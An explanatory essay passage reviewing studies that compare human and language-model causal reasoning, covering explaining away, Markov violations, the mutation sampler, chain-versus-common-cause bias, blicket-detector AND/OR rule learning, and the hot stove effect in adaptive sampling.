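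The descriptions came from economics, sociology and weather. In one, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The students learned the material and took a test on it, then answered 11 questions by moving a slider from 0 to 100, with a diagram of the causal graph still on the screen. In three questions, they judged how likely the effect was, given the state of both causes. In two, they judged how likely one cause was given the other, with no information about the effect. In the remaining six, they judged how likely a cause was when the effect had or hadn't occurred.

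*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that the students rated the effect as more likely the more causes were present, so they had understood the basic story. They explained away only weakly. When they knew the effect had occurred, they rated a cause only about 0.1 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) if the other cause was absent than if it was present. They also committed Markov violations. When they had no information about the effect, they rated one cause as more likely if the other was present.

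The explaining-away score of 0.1 is close to the 0.12 of the alarm owner who assumes many hidden causes, so it isn't clear that the students made an error there. The slider could also have contributed, because it started at 50 and students who were reluctant to move it far would have made all the differences between their answers smaller. But this can't explain the Markov violations, since students with two equal beliefs would still have given two equal answers.

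The students' answers probably did not come from beliefs about how the two causes are connected in real societies, such as that city dwellers are less religious. The experimenters chose topics that the students probably knew little about. They also varied the wording, so that some students read that high urbanization causes high mobility and others that it causes low mobility. Beliefs about real societies should have produced different answers in the different versions, but neither the topic nor the wording had a significant effect. The students could still have made a vaguer assumption, that things mentioned together tend to occur together.

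### Why people link independent causes

Rehder and Waldmann call the human tendency a "rich-get-richer" principle, in which the presence of one thing makes the others seem more likely too. This principle mainly describes the tendency, while Davis and Rehder (2020), in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, propose a mechanism called the mutation sampler. It assumes that people imagine concrete cases and count them rather than calculating with probabilities. *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments* (2023) explains that these cases may come from memory or mental simulation.

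In the alarm story, a person would start by imagining a consistent case, with the burglar, the earthquake and the alarm either all present or all absent. She then changes one detail at a time, for instance by removing the earthquake, and mostly keeps the changes that make the case more probable. Finally, she counts how many of the imagined cases with an earthquake also have a burglar.

After a very long series of cases, the count approaches the normative answer. After a few, the starting cases make up a large share, and in them the burglar and the earthquake are either both present or both absent, so the two causes seem to go together. This apparent link produces a Markov violation. It also weakens explaining away, because it raises belief in the burglar when the earthquake should lower it.

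*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025) tested a surprising prediction of this theory. In some causal structures, no combination of present and absent variables is consistent with every causal relation, so there is no natural case to start from. The theory predicts that Markov violations disappear in these structures, and they did. The violations returned at about their usual size when the experimenter changed one of the four relations from preventing its effect to producing it.

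The mutation sampler also predicts that people in a hurry will imagine fewer cases and so make larger errors. However, *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (2024) found that time pressure increased neither Markov violations nor failures to explain away. This is also a problem for theories that attribute these errors to quick rules of thumb. The mutation sampler could still be right if people imagine very few cases even when they have time. Dettki, Lake and colleagues estimated an average of 3.7 per judgment for the 48 students, which would leave little room for time pressure to reduce the number.

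If the mutation sampler is right, the human error comes from the learning algorithm, broadly defined to include the limited way people work out an answer. A machine that drew few samples from the same starting points would make the same error even if it had never been trained on human writing, though one that worked differently could avoid it.

### Four models and two versions of one paper

Dettki, Lake and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro the 11 questions. Each prompt contained the full description and one question, and the model had to reply with only a number. The preprint and the published version of the paper have different conclusions, and the results below are from the published version.

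GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini treated the causes as independent, rating one at about 50 whether the other was present or absent. GPT-3.5 violated the Markov condition more than the students did. No model fully showed explaining away, which requires a reasoner who knows that the effect occurred to lower their belief in one cause on learning that the other was present, and to raise it on learning that the other was absent. (With b = 0.1, the alarm owner's belief falls from 0.66 to 0.54 in the first case and rises to 0.89 in the second.) Gemini clearly lowered its rating when the other cause was present, but raised it by less than 2 points when the other cause was absent. GPT-4o and Claude raised their ratings strongly when the other cause was absent, but when it was present, GPT-4o lowered its rating only weakly and Claude raised its rating.

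The mutation sampler described the students' judgments better than a causal graph with ordinary probability theory did. Among the AI models, it improved the fit only for GPT-3.5. For the other three, the estimated number of imagined cases was between 26 and 44, enough that the starting cases have little influence. At least on this task, those three don't seem to share the process that may mislead people.

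The preprint's conclusions were nearly the opposite. In it, Gemini failed to explain away and violated independence more than the students did, the mutation sampler improved the fit for three of the four models, and the models appeared to rely on knowledge of economics, sociology and weather. In the published version, the evidence for associative reasoning and unequal causal strengths remains only for GPT-3.5.

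Both the model and the prompt changed between the versions. The preprint lists "Gemini-Pro", while the published paper lists Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the preprint's sample prompt, a society without high urbanization had "low" urbanization, whereas in the published one it had "normal" urbanization. "Low" could suggest a force in the opposite direction, while "normal" only means that the cause is absent. The preprint's prompt also gave a reason for each causal relation, such as the opportunities that big cities provide. These reasons may have encouraged the models to use other knowledge about cities. The paper doesn't test these changes one at a time, so the reason for the reversal is unknown. But if a few words in a prompt can change a model's judgments from human-like to normative, a single version of a task is poor evidence of which errors the model makes.

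### More than twenty models

Later studies tested many more models on the same questions. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), a short workshop paper, reports that 27 of 30 models explained away and that 24 did so more strongly than the students, whose score was 0.09. Eight models showed Markov violations when they answered directly, if every difference of more than 5 points counts as a violation. The 30 entries appear to include GPT-5 at several settings, so there were probably fewer than 30 separately trained models.

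The explaining-away score in this work is the rating of a cause when the other cause is absent minus its rating when the other is present. A model can therefore score well just by raising its belief in one cause when the other is absent, as Claude 3 Opus did in the smaller study. Explaining away usually means lowering belief in one cause after learning that the other was present, and some of the 27 models may never do this. Finding out would require comparing the three separate ratings, given when the other cause is present, absent or unknown.

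Dettki and colleagues also found in the 2026 study that most models explained away much more strongly than the students. They measured how much each model relied on the stated causes by fitting the noisy-OR formula to its answers and subtracting b from the average strength of the two causes. In the alarm example, this gives 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for the owner who assumes few hidden causes and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the other owner. Most models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum of 1. When answering directly, a smaller group of models scored lower than the students.

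A score of 1 means that the stated causes always produce the effect and that nothing else produces it. If each cause has a probability of 50%, someone who reasons this way is certain there was a burglar when the alarm rings without an earthquake, and puts the probability at 0.5 when there was an earthquake. These judgments are coherent, and they are correct if the description is complete. But if the true b is 0.5 and the true strengths are 0.8, the probability of a burglar when the alarm rings without an earthquake is only 0.64, so someone who was certain each time would be wrong in 36% of those cases.

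So the models' stronger explaining away doesn't prove that they reason better than people. The prompts didn't specify whether to ignore unmentioned causes, and Dettki and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this may have affected people and models differently. The students may have thought of a real society, where many things affect mobility, while the models may have assumed the stated causes were the only ones. Researchers could test this by telling both groups that no other causes exist, or exactly how often the effect occurs without the stated causes. If the gap in explaining away then closed, it would have come from different assumptions rather than different reasoning.

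The difference in Markov violations is harder to explain by assumptions about hidden causes, because those assumptions don't affect the answer. Most models in the 2026 study treated the two causes as independent, despite having learned from human text. But this is only weak evidence about what happens when an error is common in the training text, because this error may rarely appear there. People make it by giving an experimenter two different numbers, and few writers do anything similar. Textbooks do explain the independence principle, so a model could have learned the correct reasoning from people too.

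### Irrelevant text, nonsense names and written reasoning

A model might also get these questions right by using what it learned about the topic in training. To reduce this possibility, Dettki and colleagues replaced the variable names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". These strings have no meaning outside the prompt, so a sensible answer has to come from the stated relations or from general expectations about causes. In other prompts they inserted irrelevant text, either meaningless filler or a sentence from another topic, such as a remark about interest rates in a question about the weather. They tested every combination of these two changes with two ways of answering, directly or with a chain of thought, which made eight versions.

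Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight, with strong explaining away and almost no Markov violations. It did so even with nonsense names, so it was probably not just recalling facts about economics or the weather. In many other models, irrelevant text weakened explaining away and made Markov violations more frequent, though still less frequent than in people. It also made their answers harder to describe with a single set of strengths and a single b, especially when the names were nonsense too.

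These failures resemble the human pattern, but they depended on distraction, and smaller and older models were more sensitive to it. This fits limited processing better than a habit copied from human text, which should have appeared in the clean prompts too. But no experiment varied a model's training data or size while holding everything else constant, so neither explanation is ruled out for the minority of models that showed human-like violations in the clean prompts.

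Chain of thought helped many of the weaker models and largely restored explaining away in prompts with irrelevant text. In the workshop paper, it raised the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers and the students' by about 0.5, to 0.845. A model can become more like people while making fewer human errors because most of the 11 questions test things that people get broadly right, such as that an effect is more likely when more of its causes are present. A model that answers these sensibly will correlate well with people even if it never commits a Markov violation.

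Chain of thought didn't help every model. Dettki notes that it slightly reduced explaining away in GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were already good at it, and worsened Claude 3.5 Haiku's Markov violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with people increased little, if at all, because it was already near the highest level any model reached.

Dettki and colleagues tested only colliders, so their findings may not hold for other causal graphs. They also had no human answers for the prompts with nonsense names or irrelevant text. Students might do worse than the models at keeping track of random strings, or they might skip the irrelevant sentences. The study can show that distraction harms some models, but not whether it harms them more than it would harm people.

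### Causes in the middle of a chain

An earlier study of a different graph found a more human-like result. In *Chain Versus Common Cause*, Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely one event was to lead to another, and varied only the story around the two events. In the chain version, for example, high interest rates lead to more loan defaults, which lead to more inflation. In the common-cause version, loan defaults lead to both high interest rates and inflation. A control version contained only the link from loan defaults to inflation. The question was always about that link, which should be equally strong in all three versions.

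Keshmirian and colleagues recruited 329 people and excluded six. On a 100-point scale, ratings in the chain version were 7.5 points higher than in the control version and 8.7 points higher than in the common-cause version. The common-cause and control versions didn't differ reliably. The researchers suggest that people see the middle event of a chain as a mechanism and therefore trust it more, or that some of the first link's strength seems to carry over to the second.

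The evidence for the human effect is mixed. Both differences were statistically significant, but the paper also reports Bayes factors of 0.86 and 0.71. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference, and values slightly below 1 mean that the data hardly favour either.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a model called Luminous then answered the same questions, 100 times each at many temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses each word. At a temperature of zero, a model almost always gives its most likely answer, and GPT-4 rated chains and common causes the same. The difference appeared as the temperature rose, and for all three models it was closest to the human difference at temperatures between 1.0 and 1.9. Randomness doesn't necessarily create the bias. A model's most likely answer may be 70 for both stories, even if it has a higher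 probability of answering 80 for the chain, and that difference only shows when the model answers many times with some randomness.

Some of the apparent match could be noise, however. Keshmirian and colleagues measured how far one set of answers would have to move to turn it into the other, and this distance grows when the answers are more scattered. Even two sets of 100 purely random numbers between 0 and 100 would typically be about 4 points apart. The average ratings are more informative, because they also show the direction of the difference:

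| Story | Mean rating by the three models |
|---|---|
| Chain | 67.6 |
| Common cause | 64.9 |
| Control (one link only) | 55.1 |

The models rated chains highest, but their overall pattern differed from people's. People gave the common-cause and control versions about the same ratings, whereas the models rated the common-cause version almost 10 points higher than the control. The models' gap between chain and common cause, which is the bias in question, was only 2.7 points. The models may have responded mainly to the presence of a third event, and any longer causal story might have raised their ratings.

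Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that people can't have acquired the bias merely by intervening in the world, since models trained on text show something similar. *Biased Causal Strength Judgments in Humans and Large Language Models*, a workshop version of the study, says more cautiously that language use at least partly reflects the bias. Models could have inherited it, because people often describe a chain of events to persuade a reader that the last step is plausible. But a learner could also come to trust links in chains because writers tend to spell out the steps when they know how something works. The extra detail would then be useful evidence about the link, and a higher rating would be reasonable for people and models alike. If respondents were told exactly how often loan defaults lead to inflation, they wouldn't need such evidence, and any remaining preference for chains would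 more clearly be an error.

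## Learning whether causes work alone or only together

The burglar and the earthquake could each set off the alarm without the other. This is a disjunctive (OR) rule, where any one cause is enough. Under a conjunctive (AND) rule, the effect needs all of its causes together. A microwave, for example, runs only if it has power and somebody presses the button. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* that the causal graph is the same under both rules, with an arrow from each cause to the effect. So somebody who has found all the arrows still has to work out the rule, and both people and machines make mistakes in doing so.

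### The blicket detector

The psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the standard test, the blicket detector, in 2000. The detector is a machine that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Blickets look no different from other objects, so the participant has to work out from the machine's behaviour which objects are blickets and whether one is enough to activate it. Since blickets are imaginary, nobody can answer from memory, but people still bring general expectations about how machines work.

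In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (2014), Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues used the detector to compare children aged four and five with university students. Some participants first saw an AND machine. None of the objects A, B and C switched it on alone. A and C switched it on together, but the other two pairs did not. The experimenter then tried new objects, D, E and F, on the same machine. D failed alone three times and E once. The machine lit up whenever D and F were on it together, but participants never saw F on it alone.

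The evidence about the new objects fits both rules. Under OR, F switched the machine on by itself and D is not a blicket. Under AND, which in this experiment means the machine needs two blickets, D and F must both be blickets. Participants who had learned from the first set of objects should have answered that both are blickets.

In the second of the paper's three experiments, 92% of the 25 children said that D was a blicket, but only 25% of the 28 adults did. The groups also differed when the experimenter asked which objects would switch the machine on. 21 of the 25 children chose more than one object, while 18 of the 28 adults chose only one, so the difference didn't come from how the two groups understood the word "blicket". Only 32% of the children who had first seen an OR machine called D a blicket, which shows that the children weren't just saying yes to everything.

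The experimenter had told everyone that blickets were rare, which makes an explanation with one blicket more attractive than one with two. Adults favored OR even without this hint. In the first round of the first experiment, which didn't include it, 63% of children and 22% of adults called D a blicket. The adults' preference for OR was at least as strong in a third experiment, about flowers that make a toy bear sneeze, where none of the 27 students gave the AND answer.

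Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, gave the same test to people between preschool age and adulthood. After seeing the AND machine, 56% of children aged 6 to 7 called D a blicket, as did 60% of those aged 9 to 11 and 28% of those aged 12 to 14. The paper's figures for preschoolers and adults come from Lucas and colleagues, so it doesn't replicate the original contrast. Wente (2017) notes that the early studies of this decline with age all tested children from similar middle- to upper-middle-class families. Later studies that Wente worked on also found that adults had difficulty with AND in other cultures and social groups.

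### Why adults might expect OR

Lucas and colleagues explain the difference by what people expect before they see any evidence. In their model, the probability that the machine lights up with n blickets on it is

P(on) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(n − b))),

where g measures how reliable the machine is and b sets how many blickets it needs. If b is well below 1, one blicket is enough, and if b lies between 1 and 2, the machine needs two. The adults' answers fitted a learner who is nearly certain in advance that b is about 0.2 (the variance is 0.05). The children's answers fitted a learner with a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.9, who considers many kinds of machine possible.

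Adults could have learned their expectation from experience. Lucas and colleagues think it plausible that OR systems are more common in the world than AND systems, though they didn't count them. If so, the expectation that leads adults to this mistake usually helps them, and a learner could acquire it from the same environment without any human text.

But experience may not fully explain the difference between children and adults. Children may also search more widely among possible explanations, whatever they believe at the start, and the 2014 experiments can't distinguish a wider search from a weaker expectation. Gopnik and colleagues found tentative evidence that accumulated knowledge isn't enough to explain the difference. In a second task, participants had to explain a doll's behaviour by either its character or its situation. Without any evidence, 12- to 14-year-olds strongly favoured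 character, as adults did, but they gave up this expectation more readily than adults when the evidence contradicted it.

### What each test rules out

In the experiments so far, someone else chose the evidence people saw. Learners who choose their own tests can also fail to discover an AND rule because they run the wrong ones.

With four objects there are 15 possible sets of blickets, leaving out the empty set, and each set can go with either rule, which makes 30 hypotheses. (From here on, AND means that all the blickets must be on the machine.) Researchers measure what a test achieves by its information gain, in bits:

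information gain = log2(hypotheses before the test / hypotheses after it).

A learner gains one bit of information from a test that halves the number of hypotheses. Suppose the learner first puts object A on the machine alone. Nine of the 30 hypotheses predict that the machine will light up. These are the eight OR hypotheses that include A among the blickets and the AND hypothesis in which A is the only blicket. If the machine lights up, nine hypotheses remain and the learner gains 1.74 bits. If it stays dark, 21 remain and the learner gains 0.51 bits.

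Now suppose that A and B are in fact the blickets, and that the learner tries each object alone in turn.

| Objects tried alone so far | Hypotheses left if the rule is OR | Hypotheses left if the rule is AND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| A | 9 | 21 |
| A, B | 4 | 16 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 13 |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 11 |

Testing each of the four objects alone reveals both the rule and the blickets on the OR machine. On the AND machine, all four tests fail. A careful learner can then be certain that the rule is AND, because under OR at least one object would have worked alone, but 11 sets of blickets are still possible. A less careful learner may feel they learned nothing from the four failures.

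The AND rule isn't harder in itself, however. Suppose the learner starts with all four objects on the machine and takes off one at a time, putting each back before removing the next. If the rule is AND and the blickets are A and B, the machine goes dark when A or B is removed but stays lit when C or D is. The number of hypotheses falls from 30 to 9, 4, 2 and 1, exactly as it did for OR in the table. Under OR, the same procedure leaves 11 hypotheses. Removing objects works for AND because the absence of any one blicket keeps the light off, just as the presence of any one turns it on under OR.

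A learner who doesn't know whether causes work alone or only together can avoid favouring either rule by testing two objects together first. Any given pair would light the machine under 15 of the 30 hypotheses, so the test provides one bit of information whether or not the machine lights.

GX-Chen and colleagues built an ideal explorer that always makes the move with the largest expected information gain. With eight objects and two blickets, it needed an average of 12.7 moves under AND and 14.6 under OR. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite, with ideal explorers taking longer under AND. But that study used three objects and a list of hypotheses with seven OR structures and only four AND structures, so it didn't treat the two rules symmetrically. Whether AND is harder for an ideal learner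 depends on which hypotheses the researcher includes.

Ordinary learners naturally test possible causes one at a time, which works well in a world of mostly OR systems, where any one cause is enough. Any learner with this habit, human or artificial, will need more tests in AND systems, where causes work only together, and will get more answers wrong if it stops too soon. A machine would inherit this error from people only if it had learned the habit from them; otherwise, both would have developed it independently.

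### Language models explore and answer

GX-Chen and colleagues turned the blicket detector into a text game. At each step, a language model could put one object on the machine or take one off, and then it read whether the light was on. It could take up to 32 steps. Then it saw the full record and had to say whether each object was a blicket. Each game had either four or eight objects, and two of them were always blickets. The models included GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models and several smaller ones, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

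All the models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under AND than under OR. The ideal explorer identified every blicket under both rules. Even with each model's most successful instructions, accuracy was lowest with eight objects and an AND rule.

Part of the problem was exploration. With eight objects there are 512 hypotheses, counting the empty set. Based on the averages in the paper, GPT-4o had reduced them to one or two by the end of an OR game but to about 40 in an AND game. An agent that moved objects at random left about 30 in an OR game and 64 in an AND game. The random agent's moves don't depend on any assumption about the rule, so some of the difference must come from the game itself, perhaps because nearly all the objects start on the floor. GX-Chen and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how far each model got from the random agent's result towards a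 perfect one. GPT-4o covered 98% of that distance under OR and 38% under AND. The results varied a lot from game to game, and GPT-4o-mini did worse than the random agent under both rules.

To test inference separately from exploration, the researchers gave every model the same records, including those of the ideal explorer. All the models scored higher on AND machines with the ideal explorer's records than with GPT-4o's, so poor exploration had caused some of their errors. But only deepseek-reasoner, which was trained to reason at length before answering, came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did worse on AND machines than on OR machines.

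An expectation of an OR rule can't by itself explain the remaining errors, because the ideal explorer's record is consistent with only one hypothesis, and a learner should abandon even a strong expectation when the evidence rules it out. One of the paper's sample answers suggests a possible cause. The blickets were objects 2 and 5, and GPT-4o correctly wrote that 5 did nothing alone and that the two together switched the light on. It then incorrectly wrote that object 2 had switched the light on alone, and concluded that 5 was not a blicket. With that false observation, the record fits an OR rule. However, GX-Chen and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning need not reflect how it reached its answer.

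Asking whether an object is a "blicket" may also have caused errors. A model could understand that the machine needs both objects and still deny that an object which does nothing alone is a blicket. Lucas and colleagues addressed this by asking people to switch the machine on, and the same request would work for models. One version of GX-Chen's instructions, though, defined a blicket as an object whose position carries information about the light.

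In tests with eight objects, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini eliminated hypotheses more slowly under the AND rule when set to higher reasoning effort. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may amplify an existing preference for OR, or that these models had adapted too closely to the kinds of problem used in their training.

### Like adults, unlike children

GX-Chen and colleagues also gave the models a text version of the test with D, E and F. Most models rejected D, as the adults had, even after evidence that the machine followed an AND rule. Four-year-olds had accepted D. Children that young write very little of the text on the internet, so the models may have learned the adults' bias from that text.

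Models may share this bias with adults because they learned it from adult writing. The paper's abstract says that models "may have inherited" the bias, but its conclusion describes this as speculation and recommends research on whether human text causes it. If OR systems are in fact more common, accurate descriptions of the world would include more of them, and a model could learn to expect OR from text that contains no human mistakes. The resemblance between adults and models would then be confounded, like the resemblance between people's and models' forecasting errors.

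The comparison of how models and children explore is less convincing. Kosoy, Liu and colleagues let 85 children aged four and five play with a virtual detector for as long as they liked. The children tested an average of 12.5 combinations on AND machines and 12.4 on OR machines, counting repeats. The models stopped sooner on OR machines than on AND machines, which GX-Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign of bias. But a learner that begins with single objects needs fewer tests on OR machines, so stopping sooner can be sensible.

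The children's equal averages also combine two opposite differences. Children who had first seen examples of both kinds of machine made more tests under OR than under AND (15.4 against 12.7), while those who had seen only ambiguous examples made fewer (9.0 against 12.2). Children may be more open to an AND rule than adults are, but they aren't necessarily efficient experimenters. Many investigated questions that the ideal explorers ignored. About two thirds of them tried the same objects in a different order, and some checked whether the machine would light up with nothing on it. Only 32% of the children without clear examples collected enough evidence to settle which objects were blickets, compared with 71% of those with clear examples.

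### Writing down hypotheses and eliminating them

Without retraining the models, GX-Chen and colleagues removed most of the difficulty the models had with AND. The model first writes several hypotheses as small computer programs, each of which predicts from the objects on the machine whether the light will be on. Ordinary code then runs these programs on all past observations and deletes any that makes a wrong prediction. The model reads the remaining hypotheses and chooses a move that could disprove some of them. If none remain, it writes new ones. At the end, it answers the questions with the remaining hypotheses in view.

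Every hypothesis on the list counts equally, even an AND hypothesis that the model would normally rate as unlikely. When the list started with enough hypotheses, accuracy was no lower under AND than under OR, and GPT-4o explored the two kinds of machine more similarly.

However, the procedure also gave the models information. The instructions for writing hypotheses limited them to rules that require one blicket or all of them (AND), whereas the instructions for the ordinary game mentioned only "some hidden rule". Some of the improvement could have come from the mention of AND, but not all of it, because the models did better when they started with more hypotheses, and the instructions mentioned AND in every case. Adding the same sentence to the ordinary game would show how much it contributes.

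The repair did not change the models' training, so we can't infer much from its success about where the preference for OR came from. But it does show that the models could produce and use AND hypotheses when a procedure required it. The same may be true of adults, since they have no trouble understanding a microwave.

### Exploring, watching and proposing

Adults do much better when they can run their own tests. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, recruited 306 adults for an online version of the task with four objects, in which the blickets were called "nexioms". A third of the participants explored freely. Another third each watched one explorer's tests and results. The rest proposed their own tests but were shown the results of an explorer's tests. Half of each group had an AND machine and half had an OR machine.

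At the end, participants said which objects were nexioms. Only then did they learn that there were two possible rules, and they chose between them. For the AND machine, the share of correct answers was:

| Group | Exactly the right objects | The right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Watching | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Proposing tests, seeing another person's results | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Guessing would give a score of 0.50 for the rule, and flipping a coin for each object would get the whole set right about 6% of the time, so the proposers learned very little. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning a test helps only when the learner sees that test's own result. But the task may have misled the proposers. If they took another person's result as the answer to their own test, they were learning from false evidence, and poor answers were almost inevitable.

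The comparison between exploring and watching is cleaner because each watcher saw the same evidence as an explorer, so the explorers' advantage can't come from better evidence. It may come from timing, since an explorer can test whatever they are unsure about at that moment, while a watcher's own question may go unanswered. Explorers may also pay more attention.

Samiei and colleagues argue that adults failed the earlier test because they had to learn from somebody else's evidence, not because of a fixed limit on their reasoning. Most explorers did find the AND rule, which is evidence against a fixed limit. But the tasks differ in what evidence is available as well as in who collects it. Lucas and colleagues deliberately showed evidence about D, E and F that fitted both rules, so the answer depended on what people carried over from the first set of objects. An explorer can collect evidence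 that rules out OR, so somebody with a strong expectation of OR could fail the old test and pass the new one.

Explorers also did worse with AND machines. Of the 51 who had one, 34 found both the rule and the objects, compared with 48 of the 51 who had an OR machine. Those with AND machines also needed more tests, 9.6 on average against 6.4. Samiei and colleagues attribute this to the greater ambiguity of AND machines, but the mirror-image calculation suggests that the difference depends on where people start. The average participant began with single objects and only gradually moved to pairs, while the most successful quickly moved to combinations.

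Stopping early seems to partly explain the failures. The 34 people who succeeded made 11.2 tests on average, and the overall average was 9.6, so the 17 who failed must have averaged only about 6, roughly as many as people needed for an OR machine. Some of them may have stopped because they were less motivated, so a future study could require everyone to make at least ten tests and see whether the failures disappear.

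### GPT-5 against the average adult

Samiei and colleagues tested six language models on the same machine, 24 times under each rule. The table shows how often each model identified both the rule and the objects.

| Who explored | AND machine | OR machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
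| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| deepseek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| deepseek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

By these counts, GPT-5 did considerably better than the adults under AND (92% against 67%) and slightly better under OR. In its successful AND games it made 10.4 tests on average, slightly fewer than successful adults. The 24 games are less informative than 24 different people would be, because they consist of six arrangements of the blickets, each played four times with the model's randomness turned off. Even so, the paper understates GPT-5's AND result when its abstract says that some models "approach human-level performance" and its discussion describes GPT-5's accuracy as close to that of exploring adults.

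The paper also says that even strong models generally remain below "top human" performance on AND machines. The researchers chose these top humans, six per rule, because they had answered everything correctly, so any model that made even one mistake had to score below them. A fairer comparison would select the best people on one machine and test them on another.

All six models did worse under AND than under OR, as the adults did, but the gap was 67 percentage points for deepseek-reasoner and only 8 for GPT-5. All six learned from human text, so training on it doesn't make a large gap inevitable. The paper doesn't identify which difference in size, data or post-training accounts for GPT-5's success.

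*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Amigo AI, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the rule and the blickets every time on both ordinary AND and ordinary OR machines, even without the additional software that the study was designed to test. The instructions named both rules in advance, so the study didn't test whether the model would think of AND by itself. The model's errors appeared when the machine broke the expected pattern, for example by lighting up only 70% of the time with the right objects on it, or by changing its rule halfway through.

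A learner's preferred explanation can also affect which tests it chooses. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studied whether models look for evidence that confirms their current guess, using a longer version of the blicket game with a third rule.

### Agents trained without human text

Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, had already tried the blicket detector on reinforcement-learning agents. The agents explored a machine with three objects and then took a quiz, gaining a point for each blicket they recognised and losing one for each object they labelled wrongly. After as many as 120,000 games, agents trained with A2C and PPO2, two widely used algorithms of the time, did well on the machines they had trained on but badly on new ones. On these, the agents could still tell an AND machine from an OR machine after a few steps, but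 couldn't work out which objects were blickets.

This looks like a different error from the one adults made in the experiments by Lucas and colleagues. Those adults kept expecting OR after seeing an AND machine, whereas these agents recognised the rule but failed to apply it to a new arrangement. The researchers suspect that the agents had memorised particular patterns, but add that there may have been too few different machines for the agents to learn anything more general.

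A simpler agent, which stored a separate value for every action after every possible history, mastered the task in about 70 games. It couldn't handle a history it hadn't encountered before, so the researchers didn't test it on new machines.

Among agents that learned from recordings of other agents, those that simply copied the recorded actions scored close to zero out of a possible 3 points. A more elaborate method, which predicts actions from the reward they should lead to, scored 0.16 when it learned from random play and 2.37 when the recorded players had been forced to explore for 15 steps before the quiz. Without forced exploration, the players often moved on to the quiz before the recordings contained enough evidence to learn from.

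A2C and PPO2 normally trained on both kinds of machine, so they had little reason to develop a preference for OR. The results therefore don't show whether training mostly on OR machines would have given them one, as the environmental explanation of the adult preference predicts. Two early language models tested in the same paper, GPT-3 and PaLM, showed no clear preference for OR. With free-form instructions and clear examples of both rules, PaLM even recognised the AND machine and got the OR machine wrong, but the paper reports only one answer for each case.

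What an agent learns also depends on its reward. Kosoy, Liu and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for switching the machine on would learn to put every block on it. That works under both the AND and OR rules, so the agent would get its reward every time without finding out which blocks were blickets or how many the machine needed.

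## How choosing one's own evidence distorts beliefs

An agent that always puts every block on the detector is in a feedback loop, in which its belief about what works guides its actions, its actions determine what evidence it gets, and that evidence shapes its belief. People who rate a drug from a fixed list of patients are outside this loop because someone else chose the cases. People in daily life are mostly inside it, as are reinforcement-learning agents.

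Intervening normally protects a learner from confounding, as it protected the pill-dispensing agent that chose by coin flip. If that agent had instead stopped giving the pill once it seemed not to work, each choice would still have been an intervention, but the number of patients it saw take the pill would have depended on how the first few happened to respond.

### The hot stove effect

Suppose an action yields +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true average is 0. A learner tries it once, tries it again only if the first result was +1, and takes the average of its results as its estimate. Out of 100 such learners, the typical outcome is:

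| Results | Learners | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −1, then no second try | 50 | −1 |
| +1, then −1 | 25 | 0 |
| +1, then +1 | 25 | +1 |

The average estimate is (−50 + 0 + 25) / 100 = −0.25, even though every learner calculated correctly and the results of the 100 learners' 150 tries add up to 0. The average is too low because learners who start with bad luck stop and keep their error, while those who start with good luck continue and partly correct theirs.

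This is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and never again sat on any stove, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argue that it can make people and organisations look averse to risk and novelty when they are only repeating what has succeeded. The bias weakens if the learner adapts slowly or remembers badly, because it then returns to actions that a more efficient learner would have dropped, including some that really are bad.

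In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell proves that the bias remains even if the learner chooses a disliked option less often instead of abandoning it, and that most Bayesian learners underestimate an option's value. In the example, a Bayesian who initially considers every success rate equally likely would reach estimates of −0.33, 0 and +0.5 instead of −1, 0 and +1. The average is about −0.04, so better updating reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

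Standard learning algorithms have the same problem. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie et al., 2017) proves that observed averages are too low, in expectation, for every option whose results influence how often the algorithm picks it. The proof assumes that better results never make an option less likely to be picked, and that the results of an option the algorithm passes over don't affect its choice among the others. Several widely used algorithms meet both conditions, including some that favour options they have tried less.

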